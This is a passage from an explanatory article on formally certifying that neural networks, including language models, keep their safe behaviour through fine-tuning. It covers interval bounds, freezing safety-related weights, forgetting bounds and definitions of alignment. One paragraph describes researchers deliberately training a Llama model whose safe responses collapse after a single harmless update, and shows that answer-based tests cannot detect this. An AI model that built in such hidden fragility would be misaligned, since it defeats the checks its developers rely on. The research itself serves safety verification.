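Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy inside the box. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task was 1.00 for a 6 × 6 grid and 0.88 for 8 × 8, while ordinary retraining always succeeded. But on the original 8 × 8 lake, the ordinarily retrained agents handled 49% of the critical states safely and had no safe runs. Frozen Lake is a favourable case for SafeAdapt because the agent's input includes a marker for which lake it is on. If that marker is 0 on the original lake, the weights attached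 to it have no effect there and can change freely. Poisoned Apple has no such marker, but SafeAdapt still matched the best reward on the new task.

### Why deep networks are harder

Intervals grow looser with every layer. If one layer turns two signals a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same to the results, the exact outputs are 2a and 2b. When a and b each lie between −1 and 1, these outputs lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 after the first layer but −4 to 4 after the second because, as in the model with one weight, it ignores how the two signals are related. Ten such pairs of layers would make the range 1,024 times too wide.

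Changes to an early layer pass through all the later ones, so the search keeps the early ranges very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues concede that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen. They say that their method accepts networks of any size in principle, but that useful guarantees for large ones need careful design. Anisimov and colleagues mention that tighter bounding methods, such as CROWN, could replace intervals but would need more computation.

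*InTAct* (2025) records the range of signals that each layer receives on the old task and constrains training so that the layer's response within this range stays the same. This avoids carrying intervals through the whole network. The guarantee applies layer by layer, as long as the signals stay within the recorded ranges. *BARRIER* (2026) adapts the idea to make a model forget a chosen concept without changing its responses to neighbouring material.

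### Weight limits on language models

For language models, researchers have tried simpler limits without a certificate for the whole region, such as finding the weights responsible for safe behaviour and freezing them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four ways of finding such weights, using ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons identified with all ten sets by the number identified with at least one. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case 0.01. They couldn't reproduce the fourth method, which looks for whole layers. The measure is strict, since a single deviating set lowers it, but a developer who froze the weights found with one set would miss many that another set would have identified.

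Another idea is to allow updates only in directions that don't affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that under certain conditions this fails even if the first updates point in a harmless direction, because the curvature of the loss gradually bends the path of training towards the sensitive weights. The damage then grows at least with the fourth power of time in early training, so doubling the training time can multiply it by 16. A certified box avoids this problem because its guarantee holds at every point inside, whatever path training takes.

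The closest thing to a guarantee for models of realistic size doesn't restrict the updates at all. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, estimate the probability that a planned fine-tuning run will make a model forget a particular fact. They worked with models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights and trained only a small set of added weights. Their method has three steps:

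1. Carry out one reference run and record by how much the model prefers the correct answer to the best wrong one.
2. Repeat parts of the run with slightly shifted weights to measure how sensitive this preference is.
3. Calculate a bound on the probability that the random order of the training data will push the preference below a limit near zero.

The full bound held in all 112 test conditions. A simplified version, which assumes the sensitivities stay constant during the run, failed in 14 of them. The full bound is not a proof about the actual model, because it depends on an approximation, and Su and Zhang could not verify how accurate that approximation is over a whole run. The bound covers up to 64 listed facts per condition, each with four possible answers, and runs of 40 or 80 steps. It also requires the new training data in advance, so it suits planned updates better than learning from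 users.

### Stating "remains aligned" as a property

Certifying that a model remains aligned, meaning that it keeps behaving as its developers and society intend, would require a set of cases, a score for each response and a limit on the score. All three are easy to supply for digits. In 2026, two groups proposed formal definitions for language models.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) specify a set of requests paired with undesirable responses. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of these responses to the paired request, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one training step of any size on a given dataset. They prove that no test based only on a model's answers can establish robust alignment. They also trained models to demonstrate the problem, including a version of Llama-3.2-3B that responded safely to 95% of a set of harmful requests,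 but to only 9% after a single update on 32 harmless examples. The unmodified model stayed at 97%. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models.

The theorem doesn't rule out locally invariant domains, because computing one requires access to the weights. If a single small step could ruin a model, its safe region would be very small in that direction, and a sound calculation could not certify a larger one. But the calculation needs a way to recognise the undesirable pairs, and there may be infinitely many, since they include every wording of instructions for building a bomb.

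Springer and colleagues divide alignment into skills, such as refusing harmful requests and giving accurate medical advice. Each skill has a reference distribution of requests with ideal responses, and the model's score is the average log probability it assigns to those responses. Alignment fails if the score for any critical skill falls too far. Calculating the score doesn't require the model to generate any text. If extreme values were limited, the score would fit the definition of a locally invariant domain, with one requirement for each skill.

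A good score would not prove that the model is safe. If a model gives each of the 100 tokens in an ideal response a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact response only about once in 38,000 attempts. The score doesn't show whether the other responses are harmless paraphrases or dangerous instructions. An average can also hide rare failures. Springer and colleagues assume for convenience that the original model already matches the ideal responses perfectly. If it doesn't, an updated model certified as having hardly changed will keep the original's faults.

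Developers could instead have a second language model judge whether each response is acceptable. The certificate would then guarantee only that the judge approves, so it would be only as reliable as the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows that one can bound a judge's error rate, even on a collection of attempts to trick a model. Like GenCtrl's guarantee, however, the bound doesn't carry over to a different distribution of cases.

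SafeAdapt avoids these difficulties because each hole in the ice has a position, so a short rule can identify every move that leads into it. Even such rules can be wrong or out of date. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that carry out written rules, gives the example of an old tax schedule. Its method would certify a network that applies the old schedule as readily as one that applies the current schedule.
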